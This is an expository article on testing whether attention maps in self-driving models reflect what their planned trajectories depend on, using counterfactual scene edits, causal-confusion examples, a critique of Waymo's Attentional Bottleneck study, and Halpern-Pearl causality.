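# Counterfactual attention analysis in driving models

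## Driving models, attention maps and the claim being tested

Counterfactual attention analysis tests whether an attention map shows what a self-driving system's behaviour depends on. A driving model is a neural network that turns a description or camera view of the road into a planned trajectory or control commands. Many such models compute attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to a later internal representation. An attention map displays these weights as a heat map over the scene. The analyst edits the scene, for instance by deleting the cars ahead, runs the same model again, and compares the attention and planned driving from the two runs.

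Suppose the ego vehicle (the one the model drives) is approaching a junction with a stop sign. Two cars are already waiting at the line, the ego vehicle has begun to slow, and the model plans to stop behind them. At least three cues could account for this plan: the two cars, the stop sign, and the ego vehicle's own deceleration over the last few seconds, which many models receive as an input and could simply continue. The attention map highlights the cars, so it is natural to infer that the model brakes because of them, even though either of the other cues could explain the same plan.

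The map explains the braking only if the plan would be different without the cars and the highlighted weights are part of the reason. The heat map alone doesn't establish either condition. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) describes the maps of a Waymo driving model as "plausible visual evidence of what triggered a particular behavior", and supports this with a few edited scenes. In one, the attention moved to a stop sign after the vehicles were removed. How strongly such a result supports the claim depends on the model's inputs, how it learned to drive, and what an attention weight is.

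### What goes in and what comes out

Some driving models work directly from camera images. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) used a network to predict the curvature of the car's path, which determines the steering angle, from small frames from one front camera. The current successors to such models are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and text and produce both language and a trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, takes four camera streams and the ego vehicle's recent motion, then produces a written reasoning trace and a 6.4-second trajectory.

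Other models take as input a top-down drawing of a separate perception system's results. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) uses a drawing that covers 80 by 80 metres at 20 centimetres per pixel. Separate image layers show the road map with its stop signs and crossings, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, other road users as boxes, the ego vehicle as a box, and its positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. Every other car can be deleted from this input by blanking its box in one layer, without having to invent the road behind it as in a photograph.

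The third option replaces the picture with a list of objects. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) represents each vehicle within 30 metres as a row of six numbers: speed, two coordinates, orientation, width and length. It represents segments of the route in the same form. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extends the list to pedestrians, static obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, using a box to mark the stopping line for the last two. It also adds a coarse map of the road. An analyst can remove a cue by deleting its row.

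The output is usually a short trajectory, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. It can consist of waypoints, which are positions at equal time intervals, so their spacing gives the planned speed. It can also include a path, whose points are equally spaced along the ground and give the shape of the route but not the speed. PlanT 2.0 produces eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart, from which the controller derives the speed, and twenty path points one metre apart, which determine the steering. An analyst has to look at the output that the behaviour in question would change. Braking for a stop sign should show in the waypoints, while pulling out around a slow car may change only the path.

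### Imitation learning and causal confusion

All these models learned largely by imitation. Engineers record an expert driver and adjust the network until its output matches what the expert did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of an observation $X$ and an expert action $A$. The expert may be human, as in the 26 million examples behind ChauffeurNet, or a rule-based program with privileged information, as in the roughly 500,000 simulated samples behind PlanT 2.0. The training objective scores the network on matching the expert's action, not on having the same reason for it.

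*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of what can go wrong. Suppose the camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can achieve low training error by braking when the light is on. It has then mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, and it fails to brake on the road, where no human driver presses the pedal to turn the light on. A second network with the dashboard masked out has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car.

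The usual test on held-out recordings does not reveal this error, called causal confusion. Past states and actions influence both what the car observes now and what the expert does now, so the misleading correlation holds in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the network's own actions determine what it observes next. De Haan and colleagues cited an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used a photorealistic driving game to compare two networks of the same architecture, one with the car's past positions as an input and one without. The network with history predicted the recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it controlled the car, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice the collisions.

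Bansal and colleagues warned, for example, that a network might learn to stop for a stop sign only if the car's past motion shows it slowing down, and would then never stop when driving the car itself. To prevent this, they erased the past positions in half of the training examples.

Later models have the same problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the current speed out of PlanT 2.0 because including it made the driving worse, which they attributed to causal confusion. They still found a similar shortcut. Their expert steers out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and the model learned to use its own rotation as a sign that the lane is free. When they rotated the ego vehicle by 10 to 15 degrees in scenes with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. Alpamayo-1.5 relies even more on past motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola,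 Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted one input at a time and measured how far the plan moved along the road. In a sample of unusual events such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, deleting the motion history moved the plan about twelve times as far as blanking the cameras. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes such shortcuts as an open challenge for models that learn to drive from demonstrations.

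At the junction, the ego vehicle's own deceleration is a serious alternative explanation to the cars. It may also be hard to spot on an attention map, since a model can receive it through an input that isn't part of the image.

### What an attention weight is

In a model with a top-down or camera input, the simplest form of attention assigns one weight to each place. A convolutional network first reduces the input to a grid of feature vectors $f_1, \dots, f_L$. A small learned network gives each place a score $e_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

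$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} \exp(e_j)}$$

The model then multiplies each feature vector by its weight, $a_i = \alpha_i f_i$, and passes on the result in place of the original features. Kim and Bansal's model uses a 50 by 50 grid, so it has 2,500 weights that sum to 1, each for a patch of road 1.6 metres across.

Because the weights have a fixed total, editing one part of a scene can change the weights on the others. Suppose a scene has only three places: the cars with a score of 3, a stop sign with a score of 1, and a stretch of empty road with a score of 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the cars are deleted and their place also scores 0, the stop sign's weight rises to 0.58, although its score is unchanged. A heat map would show attention moving to the stop sign, even though the model's processing of the sign up to that point has not changed.

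Object-list models, and most current camera models, use the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Its units are tokens: a vector for each object, each patch of image or each word, and in PlanT 2.0 also one for each output point. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the second token's value flows into the first:

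$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. The softmax produces a square table of weights in which each row sums to 1. The entry in row $y$ and column $o$ might measure how much the waypoint token $y$ uses information from the object token $o$.

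A transformer computes many such tables. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries and keys, and the layers run one after another. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers of eight heads, so a scene that yields 50 tokens yields 64 tables and 160,000 weights. Showing a single attention map for such a model requires choosing how to reduce these weights to one number per object. After the first layer, the token that began as the stop sign also carries information from the tokens around it, and a bypass called the residual connection carries each token's earlier content forward whatever the weights are. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) distinguishes an attention weight, which measures how strongly information from an object is mixed into an output token, from the object's causal impact on the output.

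### Observing and intervening

Collecting many drives and checking which cues accompany braking would not show which cue the model relies on at the junction, because the cars, the stop sign and the deceleration appear together. Cars queue at stop signs, and a vehicle about to stop has usually begun to slow.

Cercola and colleagues give an example of this difficulty. In 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, the distance that Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover correlated with the ego vehicle's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to the object (0.009). A good driver might have produced similar figures, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none of the scenes required braking. Stronger evidence against the model came from simulated pairs of scenes that were identical except that one had an obstacle in the lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of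 the sampled plans ran into the space it occupied.

One of the two procedures relies on observation and the other on intervention. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a green light at a junction. An observer can ask what tends to accompany the car's proceeding. Someone who intervenes can ask what would change if the light turned red. A counterfactual question is about a particular past case: given that the car proceeded, would it have done so had the light been red? In the usual notation, $p(A \mid X)$ is the probability of an action among the cases where $X$ happened to occur, and $p(A \mid do(X))$ is its probability when someone sets $X$ from outside, which cuts $X$ off from its usual causes. For example, switching the dashboard light on by hand does not make the human driver brake.

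Anyone with access to a neural network that drives can test whether a cue affects its driving by changing that cue, keeping every other input fixed (and the random seed, if the model samples its plans), and running it again. This is impossible with a human driver, because nobody can replay the same moment with one thing changed. The test shows only how the model responds to the cue. It can't establish which cue should have determined the driving (the governing cue), because that depends on traffic law and good sense.

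### Four claims

When someone says that a model "focuses on the correct cue", they may mean any of the following.

1. The attention responds to the cue. Remove the cars and the map changes.
2. The driving depends on the cue. Remove the cars, in circumstances where nothing else calls for braking, and the plan changes.
3. The dependence passes through the attention. The cars alter the plan by way of the attention weights.
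4. The model follows the right rule across scenes. It stops for cars when they block the way, for the sign when they do not, and for neither when neither applies.

Each needs its own test. Comparing the maps of the original and edited scenes is enough to show whether attention responds, but the softmax arithmetic above makes some response almost inevitable, and that response may have nothing to do with the driving. Kim and Canny grouped the attention on their camera images into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn, and measured the effect on the steering prediction. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. They had expected something like this because an attention layer has to pass on whatever might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers determine what does.

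We can test whether the driving depends on the cue without an attention map, by changing the cue and checking whether the plan changes. ChauffeurNet had no attention layer, yet Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and another 20 with and without other vehicles, and the model behaved correctly in all of them. *What Do They See?* (2026) does the equivalent for VLA models by erasing each detected object from the camera images and measuring how far the trajectory shifts. Such a test can miss dependence when something else also calls for braking. If the stop sign is still in place, deleting the cars may leave the plan unchanged even if the model relies on them. A model can also respond to a cue, but not enough. A simple classifier reading Alpamayo-1.5's internal representation could tell almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, and at a range of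 8 metres most of the model's plans braked nearly to a stop but still ended inside the obstacle.

Testing the claim about the route of the effect requires intervening on the attention weights themselves, because a cue can control the plan without passing through them. In the original PlanT, for example, the state of the traffic light is a single red-or-green flag that enters the computation after the transformer. The model could therefore brake for every red light without the light ever appearing in an attention map over its objects.

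A single edited scene, however clear its result, is not enough to show that a model follows the right rule. The test has to cover many scenes, including some where the cue is present but should make no difference. For example, PlanT 2.0 correctly plans a path around roadworks in its lane, but it also swerved when Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or to the right of the ego vehicle's lane.

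## The 2020 Waymo experiment with vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights

Kim and Bansal wanted to add an attention map that people could read to ChauffeurNet, which had none. Most of their paper is about how to build such a network, and the edited scenes take up one short paragraph and half a figure. The network's design matters for judging the edits because it determines what can influence the plan without appearing on the map.

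### Why ordinary attention was not enough

ChauffeurNet has two main parts. A convolutional network called FeatureNet turns the top-down drawings into a grid of feature vectors. A recurrent network called AgentRNN uses the grid to produce a trajectory of ten points, one at a time, spaced 0.2 seconds apart. The traffic lights and the other road users each come as a sequence of five drawings covering the past second, so the network has some information about how the road users are moving.

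The simplest way to add attention is to put a layer of attention weights between the two parts. Kim and Bansal tried this first. They called the resulting maps "vague and verbose" because the maps highlighted every object that could conceivably matter. The planned trajectories also got worse, as measured by the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of the model's trajectory and the expert's.

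They argue that driving requires two kinds of information. A driver reacts to a few objects but also needs a general picture of the road layout, like the one a navigation app gives at a glance. If all of this information has to pass through the attention layer, the weights must stay high across the whole layout, so the attention map highlights nearly everything. Passing the layout through a narrower channel produced either dense maps or worse driving. They therefore sent the objects through a narrow channel with attention and the layout through a wide channel without it.

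### From 2,500 places to one vector

In the narrow channel, FeatureNet encodes all the input drawings into a 50 by 50 grid, with a vector of 128 numbers at each place. The attention layer scales each vector by its weight, which gives the attended feature $a_i = \alpha_i f_i$. The model then joins each $a_i$ to a vector $v_i$ that encodes the place's position, passes the pair through a small network $g_{\mathrm{MLP}}$, and adds up the results over all $l = 2{,}500$ places:

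$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{l} g_{\mathrm{MLP}}([\mathbf{a}_i; \mathbf{v}_i])$$

The position code, made of sines and cosines of the coordinates, is included because a sum discards the order of its terms. Without it, a car ahead and an identical car behind would add about the same amount to $\mathbf{z}$.

This sum is the bottleneck. The grid holds 320,000 numbers and $\mathbf{z}$ is a single vector, so $\mathbf{z}$ can't hold most of the detail in the scene, and training favours whatever helps predict the expert's trajectory. Kim and Bansal took the idea from the information bottleneck, a method of training networks to keep only the information in the input that helps predict the target, and imposed the limit through the sum itself.

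The equation also gives the best argument for taking the map seriously. Where the map is dark, the weight is close to zero, so $a_i$ is also close to zero (unless the feature vector is very large) and the features there hardly affect $\mathbf{z}$.

An object on a dark patch may still affect $\mathbf{z}$ noticeably, because FeatureNet has a large receptive field and each feature vector depends on a wide area of the drawing. The vector at a stop sign, for example, may carry information about the cars queuing beside it.

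The attention layer further widens the area that influences each place's score. It runs three convolutions in parallel and combines them into a score. One covers each place alone, and the other two also sample neighbours two and four places away respectively. At 1.6 metres per place, the widest reaches 6.4 metres in each direction. Kim and Bansal wanted the layer to distinguish a pedestrian who is running from one who is running towards a crossing. This design improved both the trajectories and the sparsity of the maps, but the highlights tended to fall between objects. Adding the position code realigned the highlights with the objects but slightly reduced accuracy. Because the convolutions sample neighbouring places, deleting a car from a scene can directly change a nearby stop sign's score, in addition to any change caused by the softmax dividing up a fixed total.

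ChauffeurNet was also trained to predict where other road users would go. This requires attending to all of them, which would ruin a map meant to pick out the few that matter for the ego vehicle's plan. Kim and Bansal therefore gave the prediction task a separate encoder and attention layer, and fed its attended features into the narrow channel as extra input. All their measures improved. The final model seems to include this addition, so information about a car may pass through two sets of attention weights, only one of which appears in the heat map.

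The researchers trained the model on ChauffeurNet's 26 million examples, about 60 days of driving, with ChauffeurNet's usual training objectives. None of these objectives specifies where attention should go, so the network learned whatever attention weights helped it plan.

The maps became much sparser. Kim and Bansal measured sparsity by the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$, which is about 7.8 when the weight is spread evenly over 2,500 places and falls as it concentrates. The shorter workshop version of the paper shows maps on a colour scale that runs up to 0.025, roughly sixty times the even share of 0.0004. The sparser maps are easier to read, since a reader can usually tell which object is highlighted, but they can still be wrong about what drives the plan.

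### The branch that bypasses attention

The wide channel has its own copy of FeatureNet, identical in architecture, which encodes a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of the input drawings. Its features, $\mathbf{F}_{\mathcal{S}}$, go to AgentRNN without any attention weights. The model attaches a copy of $\mathbf{z}$ to each of these feature vectors, and AgentRNN computes each step of the plan from the combination:

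$$\mathbf{p}_k, B_k = \mathrm{AgentRNN}(k, \mathbf{F}_{\mathcal{S}}, \mathbf{z}, M_{k-1}, B_{k-1})$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the next point of the trajectory, $B_k$ is a map of where the ego vehicle's box will be, and $M_{k-1}$ is a memory of the points predicted so far.

A lot depends on what $\mathcal{S}$ contains. Kim and Bansal give "road lane geometry and connectivity information" as an example. Lane geometry is drawn in the roadmap, a three-channel image that also includes the stop signs and crossings. Their diagram of the inputs puts $\mathcal{S}$ in the top row, which appears to consist of the roadmap, the speed limits, the ego vehicle's past positions and its current box. The row below appears to contain the route, the traffic lights and the other road users.

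If that reading is right, AgentRNN receives every stop sign directly. If the attention layer gave zero weight to a sign and everything near it, the vector $\mathbf{z}$ would contain no information about the sign, but $\mathbf{F}_{\mathcal{S}}$ would still include it. The model could then stop at the line even though the attention map didn't highlight the sign. The map could also highlight a sign when AgentRNN got its information about that sign from the other branch.

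The ego vehicle's own deceleration, visible in the trail of past positions as dots that get closer together, also bypasses the attention layer. Kim and Bansal say they used ChauffeurNet's training strategy, which includes erasing this trail in half the examples, so the model should depend on it less. But the attention map can't show how much the model still depends on it.

Vehicles and traffic lights, by contrast, seem to enter only through the narrow channel, so anything they contribute to the plan has to pass through $\mathbf{z}$. The attention map is therefore at least a reasonable guide to where information about them came in, although testing whether the attention weights themselves mediate the effect would require changing those weights directly.

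Kim and Bansal criticised an earlier model by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which attends to whole objects, for also taking in the entire scene by another route, which they said "may compromise the causality of the attention". Their own model also has a second route, but it is narrower and sensibly excludes vehicles. The objection still applies to everything drawn in the roadmap, including the stop sign in one of their two main examples.

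### Deleting the vehicles and changing the light

In the counterfactual test, Kim and Bansal either removed the moving objects from the scene or changed the traffic lights from red to green. They then compared the attention maps before and after the edit.

In the vehicle example, the original map highlighted the vehicles ahead. When the vehicles were gone, the new map highlighted a stop sign. In the traffic light example, the original map highlighted the red lights. After the lights were changed to green, the new map highlighted the vehicles ahead.

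The caption abbreviates these results as "vehicles ahead → a stop sign" and "red lights → vehicles ahead". The arrows show where the attention moved, not what was edited. In the first example, the edit removed only the cars, and attention moved to a stop sign that was part of the roadmap in both versions of the scene. In the second, attention moved to vehicles that were already there while the light was red.

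Turning a traffic light green is also closer to deleting it than it sounds. These models receive a drawing in which the centre line of each lane has a shade of grey that shows the state of the light, brightest for red and darkest for green. Bansal and colleagues note that ChauffeurNet uses the same shade for green lights and lights whose state is unknown. If the 2020 model kept that convention, turning a light green and erasing it are the same edit. This fits Kim and Bansal's description of both edits as "getting rid of" part of the scene.

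Both results are what one would hope for. A driver should watch the queue ahead if there is one, and otherwise the stop sign. When a light turns green, the driver needs to watch for cars that haven't moved yet. Kim and Bansal concluded that the model "successfully focuses on the correct cues in specific situations".

### The cases where the map looked wrong

The other half of the same figure shows scenes in which the model appeared to give too little attention to something important. In the example, the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes at a junction, although a careful driver looks both ways before turning right. However, the map did highlight the oncoming lanes in another sequence in the paper, at a T-junction.

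Kim and Bansal offered two explanations and did not choose between them. The model may have failed to take the oncoming lanes into account, or it may have handled them properly and the attention map failed to reflect this.

The bypass makes the second explanation quite plausible. The oncoming lanes are part of the lane geometry, so AgentRNN receives them whether or not the attention map highlights them. But it can only get information about a car approaching in one of those lanes through $\mathbf{z}$. Adding such a car to the scene and checking whether the planned turn waits for it could distinguish the two explanations. The paper reports no such test.

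If an attention map can fail to highlight something the model uses, it can also highlight something the model doesn't use. Kim and Bansal treated the attention on the stop sign as evidence that the model was using the right cue, but they treated the missing attention on the oncoming lanes as possibly just a bad explanation. Without an independent check on the driving, either result could reflect how the model drives or a flaw in the map. The model may have planned to stop because of the sign, or the map may have highlighted the sign while the plan depended on something else.

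### How much the edited scenes establish

The shift of attention to a stop sign suggests that the network scores stop signs above most other things, at least in that scene. The softmax guarantees that weight taken off the vehicles goes elsewhere, but it could have spread over the road surface or moved to a parked car. The network may have scored the sign just as highly before the edit, with the vehicles scoring higher.

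Beyond that, the evidence is limited. Kim and Bansal chose the examples, and they don't say in the main text how many scenes they edited or how often the attention moved to a sensible place. They mention more examples in the supplementary material, which would help show that the effect was not a single lucky case, but we can't calculate a success rate from successes they selected.

The main text also doesn't report a control edit, meaning an edit of similar size that should not matter. One could delete a few cars parked on a side street, or cars well behind the ego vehicle, and see how much the attention map changes. If attention shifted as much after those deletions, its move to the stop sign would look much less impressive. These deletions are easy to make in a bird's-eye drawing because the cars are only boxes.

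The most serious omission is that the main text does not compare the trajectories the model planned before and after each edit. In the stop-sign example, a model using the cues properly should plan to stop behind the queue in the original scene and at the line in the edited one. Because it has to stop in both cases, even a correct response might shift the stopping point by only a few metres, or not at all if the queue was no obstacle, but any shift would be measurable. The main text shows that the attention moved to the sign, but not whether the car would have stopped for it.

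The omission is a little surprising, because Kim had already published a way of checking attention against the output. In 2017, Kim and Canny used a blob-masking test to find the regions that had no effect on the steering, then erased them from the map that the user sees. The 2020 main text reports no such filtering. Perhaps Kim and Bansal thought the bottleneck made it unnecessary, since a network with so little capacity there is less likely to let irrelevant regions through. That hypothesis is reasonable but needs testing, and roadmap information can also enter the network without passing through the bottleneck.

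The reported accuracy gains don't rule out causal confusion, because they were measured on recorded driving, where it doesn't show. Kim and Bansal found that the new design slightly improved on the original ChauffeurNet in ADE, and the journal version, *Towards an Interpretable Deep Driving Network by Attentional Bottleneck* (2021), also reports improved accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had already run into a similar problem. On 10,000 recorded examples, their simplest model made smaller errors than their final one, but the final one drove far better in simulation, where each model's own plans moved the car.

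### The earlier test of ChauffeurNet's behaviour

Bansal and colleagues made the missing comparison of driving in 2018 for an older model, ChauffeurNet. Their test, which they called input ablation, used 20 scenarios for stop signs and 20 for other vehicles.

The simulator first replayed a recorded drive for at least eight seconds to fill in the trail of past positions. The model then planned a trajectory, a simulated vehicle followed it, and the software redrew the scene from the vehicle's new position. This cycle repeated until the end of the segment, so an error in one plan could carry over to the next, which a comparison of two still scenes would not show. Bansal and colleagues concluded from the model's perfect record that it had learned to respond to the right features for a stop sign and a stopped vehicle.

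Most of the evidence that the model responds to the cue itself comes from the scenes without it. A model that had learned to stop at every junction, or wherever the road layout looked like a usual place for a stop sign, would pass all the scenarios with a stop sign but fail when the sign was removed and the junction remained.

Still, these were probably easy scenarios. Bansal and colleagues had built five versions of ChauffeurNet, ranging from little more than plain imitation to a final version that also trained on artificially disturbed trajectories and on penalties for collisions and leaving the road. All five did well on another set of 20 scenarios that only required stopping for a stop sign. The final version was less reliable on a harder task, hitting the parked car in 10% of the scenarios where it had to steer around one. Also, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a fairly high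 failure rate. Even if the scenarios were independent draws from everyday driving, a model that failed 13% of the time would get through all 20 about once in 16 attempts.

The 2020 evidence about attention and the 2018 evidence about behaviour come from different networks, so they cannot simply be combined. The 2018 model had no attention layer, and its AgentRNN read the full grid of features from all the inputs. Kim and Bansal trained the 2020 model from scratch, with a second encoder, a bottleneck and a new division of the inputs between two branches. Given the same data and training objectives, it may well have kept the older model's good behaviour at stop signs. Even so, that behaviour would not show that the heat map is connected to how the model drives, because the roadmap bypasses the attention layer and a model can therefore obey stop signs perfectly without relying on attention.

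## Choosing which cue to change and predicting the result

In the Waymo stop-sign example, the ego vehicle has to stop with or without the edit, so the edit is a weak test of a prediction about the driving. Anyone who had written down such a prediction would have noticed this. Researchers should therefore choose the edit and predict its result together, before looking at the new attention map.

### Writing the prediction down

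Heat maps are easy to explain after the fact. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps to explain programs that learn video games by trial and error. In 40 of them, the researchers inferred from the highlighted areas what the program had learned, but they had backed up only 3 with a more direct experiment. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had this support. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

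Atrey and colleagues recommend wording each explanation in a fixed form: the map highlights X, so the program has learned to recognise Y, which results in behaviour Z. They applied this to *Breakout*, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation was that the program had learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the highlighting should follow the gap when it moves. When they reflected the brick pattern from left to right, the highlighting did not follow the gap.

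For a driving model, the prediction needs four entries. Suppose two cars are queuing at a stop sign and the edit deletes them both:

1. In the original scene the rear car governs, because the ego vehicle reaches it first.
2. In the edited scene the stop sign governs.
3. Attention moves from the cars to the stop sign, and not to the road surface or to cars parked nearby.
4. The ego vehicle still stops, but at the line, about two car lengths further on.

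The first two entries come from traffic rules and common sense, so someone who has never seen the model's maps can fill them in. This keeps the analyst from picking the governing cue just because the map highlighted it. The third entry has to name places where the weight should not go, because the softmax always moves it somewhere. The fourth has to say which quantity should change and by roughly how much, or almost any change in the plan will look like a success.

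It also helps to write down what a rival explanation predicts. A model that is just continuing its own deceleration would stop with or without the cars, perhaps in about the same place as a model that obeys the sign. Deleting only the cars is therefore a poor way to tell the two apart. Deleting the sign as well is much better, because a model that was responding to the cars and the sign should then keep driving.

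### Five kinds of edit

Removing a cue tests whether the cue is necessary for this behaviour in this scene, while adding one tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour against a given background. The two tests can give different results, as the worked example below shows.

Predictions about added cues need to be especially precise. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into driving scenes and compares the trajectories that several models plan before and after. Some models barely changed their trajectory and drove into the hazard. Some reacted strongly but moved the wrong way or not far enough, and others avoided the hazard but passed too close to it. Because a large change in trajectory can still be a bad response, the prediction should include the direction of the change and the clearance from the hazard.

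Changing a cue's state, for example turning a red light green, tests whether the model uses what the cue means and not just its presence. But other things in the scene may depend on that state. If the light had been green, the car waiting in front would have moved off too. When Chembu and colleagues work out the right answer to such a question for CausalDriveBench, they let the waiting car move off but don't change a car in the next lane that is responding to another signal out of view. This is right for asking what would have happened on the road. To isolate the model's use of the light, the analyst should leave the waiting car where it is and accept a slightly odd scene. The predictions are opposite because the ego vehicle should drive on if the car ahead has gone and stay put if it hasn't.

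Moving a cue tests whether the response depends on its position. For example, PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks even when they were in the opposite lane. Because the object stays in the scene, any change in the plan can't be due to the number of objects.

Replacing one cue with another is the hardest edit to interpret. If a stop sign replaces a stopped car, two things change at once, and the result only shows how the model's response to one differs from its response to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* illustrates this kind of contrast with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving empty-handed, but not compared with buying it. Similarly, if a model plans to stop both for the car and for the sign that replaces it, it may be responding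 to both cues or to neither. Testing each cue separately requires two more scenes, one with both cues and one with neither.

### Active, dormant and distractor cues

Most objects in a street scene don't affect what the ego vehicle should do at that moment. Chembu and colleagues sort objects into three groups. Their example is a car driving through a junction with a green light, a pedestrian standing by the crossing, and a car parked on the right.

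The green light is active: the ego vehicle proceeds because of it. Formally, an object $X$ is active if

$$S(\mathcal{G}) \neq S(\mathcal{G}^{-X})$$

where $S$ is the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and change of heading, $\mathcal{G}$ is the scene, and $\mathcal{G}^{-X}$ is the same scene with $X$ absent throughout the preceding two seconds. The two seconds matter. If the ego vehicle has just passed the light, deleting it from the latest frame alone should change nothing, although without a green light the vehicle would not be in the junction. With a model that takes in several past frames, the analyst has to make the edit in all of them.

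The pedestrian is dormant, meaning they don't affect the driving now but could within half a second by taking a single realistic action, such as stepping into the road. Chembu and colleagues apply this definition strictly. They count a pedestrian at the kerb who is moving towards the road, but not one who is standing still and facing away, or a parked car whose door might conceivably open.

The parked car is a distractor, which is visible but neither active nor dormant.

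Active cues are the natural targets for removal. Distractors suit control edits, since deleting one should not change the plan. The control should be comparable to the target, so a large vehicle that looks close is better than a small sign on the far pavement. Dormant cues allow two edits. Deleting a pedestrian beside the road should not change the plan, while moving them into the road should make the model brake. A model that slows down for every pedestrian, wherever they are, would fail the deletion test because its plan would change.

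The groups describe what a sensible driver responds to, so they are only predictions about the model. An object's group also depends on the route. A car on the left may be dormant while the ego vehicle goes straight on, but active when it has to change lanes to the left. Labelling is also harder than it looks. Chembu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft the labels, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of 3,189 scenes. Of those corrections, 90% changed an object's group, most often from a cause to a distractor. It seems wise to have a second person check the labels before running the test.

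The definition of an active cue has a gap because it relies on removing one object at a time. If a stopped car and a stop sign would each make the ego vehicle stop, neither is active under the formula. Chembu and colleagues address this when they write the answers to their questions, by checking whether any remaining cue would produce the same behaviour.

### A stopped car and a stop sign

Two cues are redundant when each is sufficient for the same behaviour, so that removing one alone changes nothing. Running all four combinations, with each cue present or removed, can detect this. The speeds below are invented to show what a model that responds properly to both cues might plan for a few seconds ahead.

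| Invented planned speed | Stop sign present | Stop sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped car present** | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Stopped car absent** | 0 m/s | 10 m/s |

Write $Y(c, s)$ for the planned speed, where $c$ is 1 if the car is present and $s$ is 1 if the sign is. Starting from the original scene with both cues, the removals give

$$Y(0,1) - Y(1,1) = 0, \qquad Y(1,0) - Y(1,1) = 0, \qquad Y(0,0) - Y(1,1) = 10.$$

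Removing only the car or only the sign has no effect, but removing both raises the speed from 0 to 10 m/s. Adding either cue to the empty road lowers the speed from 10 m/s to 0.

The two single removals alone can't distinguish this model from one that ignores both cues. The next table shows how to tell them apart, using invented speeds in m/s for four hypothetical models that all plan to stop in the original scene. The ego vehicle's past motion is the same throughout.

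| Hypothetical model | Both cues | Car only | Sign only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for either cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops only for cars | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops only for signs | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Continues its own deceleration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting only the car identifies the model that stops only for cars, but the other three still look identical. Deleting only the sign likewise identifies the model that stops only for signs. Only deleting both the car and the sign distinguishes a model that responds properly to both cues from one that responds to neither and slows down anyway.

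The table also affects what to predict for attention. In a model that stops for either cue, deleting the car should move attention to the sign while the planned speed stays at zero. This result wouldn't show whether the attention matters. It is more informative to delete the sign as well and see whether the model drives on.

### Which cue caused the stop?

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the usual "but-for" test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Removing a single cue is a but-for test. The test fails under overdetermination, where two causes are each enough to produce the effect.

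Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, consider two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match would burn it all down. By the but-for test neither match caused the fire. Their solution is to ask whether the fire depends on one match under some other circumstances, such as the second arsonist never having dropped his. Their definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, has three conditions. Put in terms of cues and driving, they are roughly these:

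1. The cue is present and the behaviour occurs.
2. There is some setting of the other cues under which changing this cue stops the behaviour. With this cue left as it was, the behaviour must persist even if only some of those other changes take place.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.)

In their notation, the core of the second condition is

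$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w']\ \neg\varphi$$

which means that the behaviour $\varphi$ does not occur when someone sets the cue $X$ to a different value $x'$ and the other cues $W$ to chosen values $w'$. To test the stopped car, take away the stop sign. The model now plans 0 m/s with the car and 10 m/s without it, so the car is a cause of the stop in the original scene. The same reasoning with the car taken away makes the sign a cause too.

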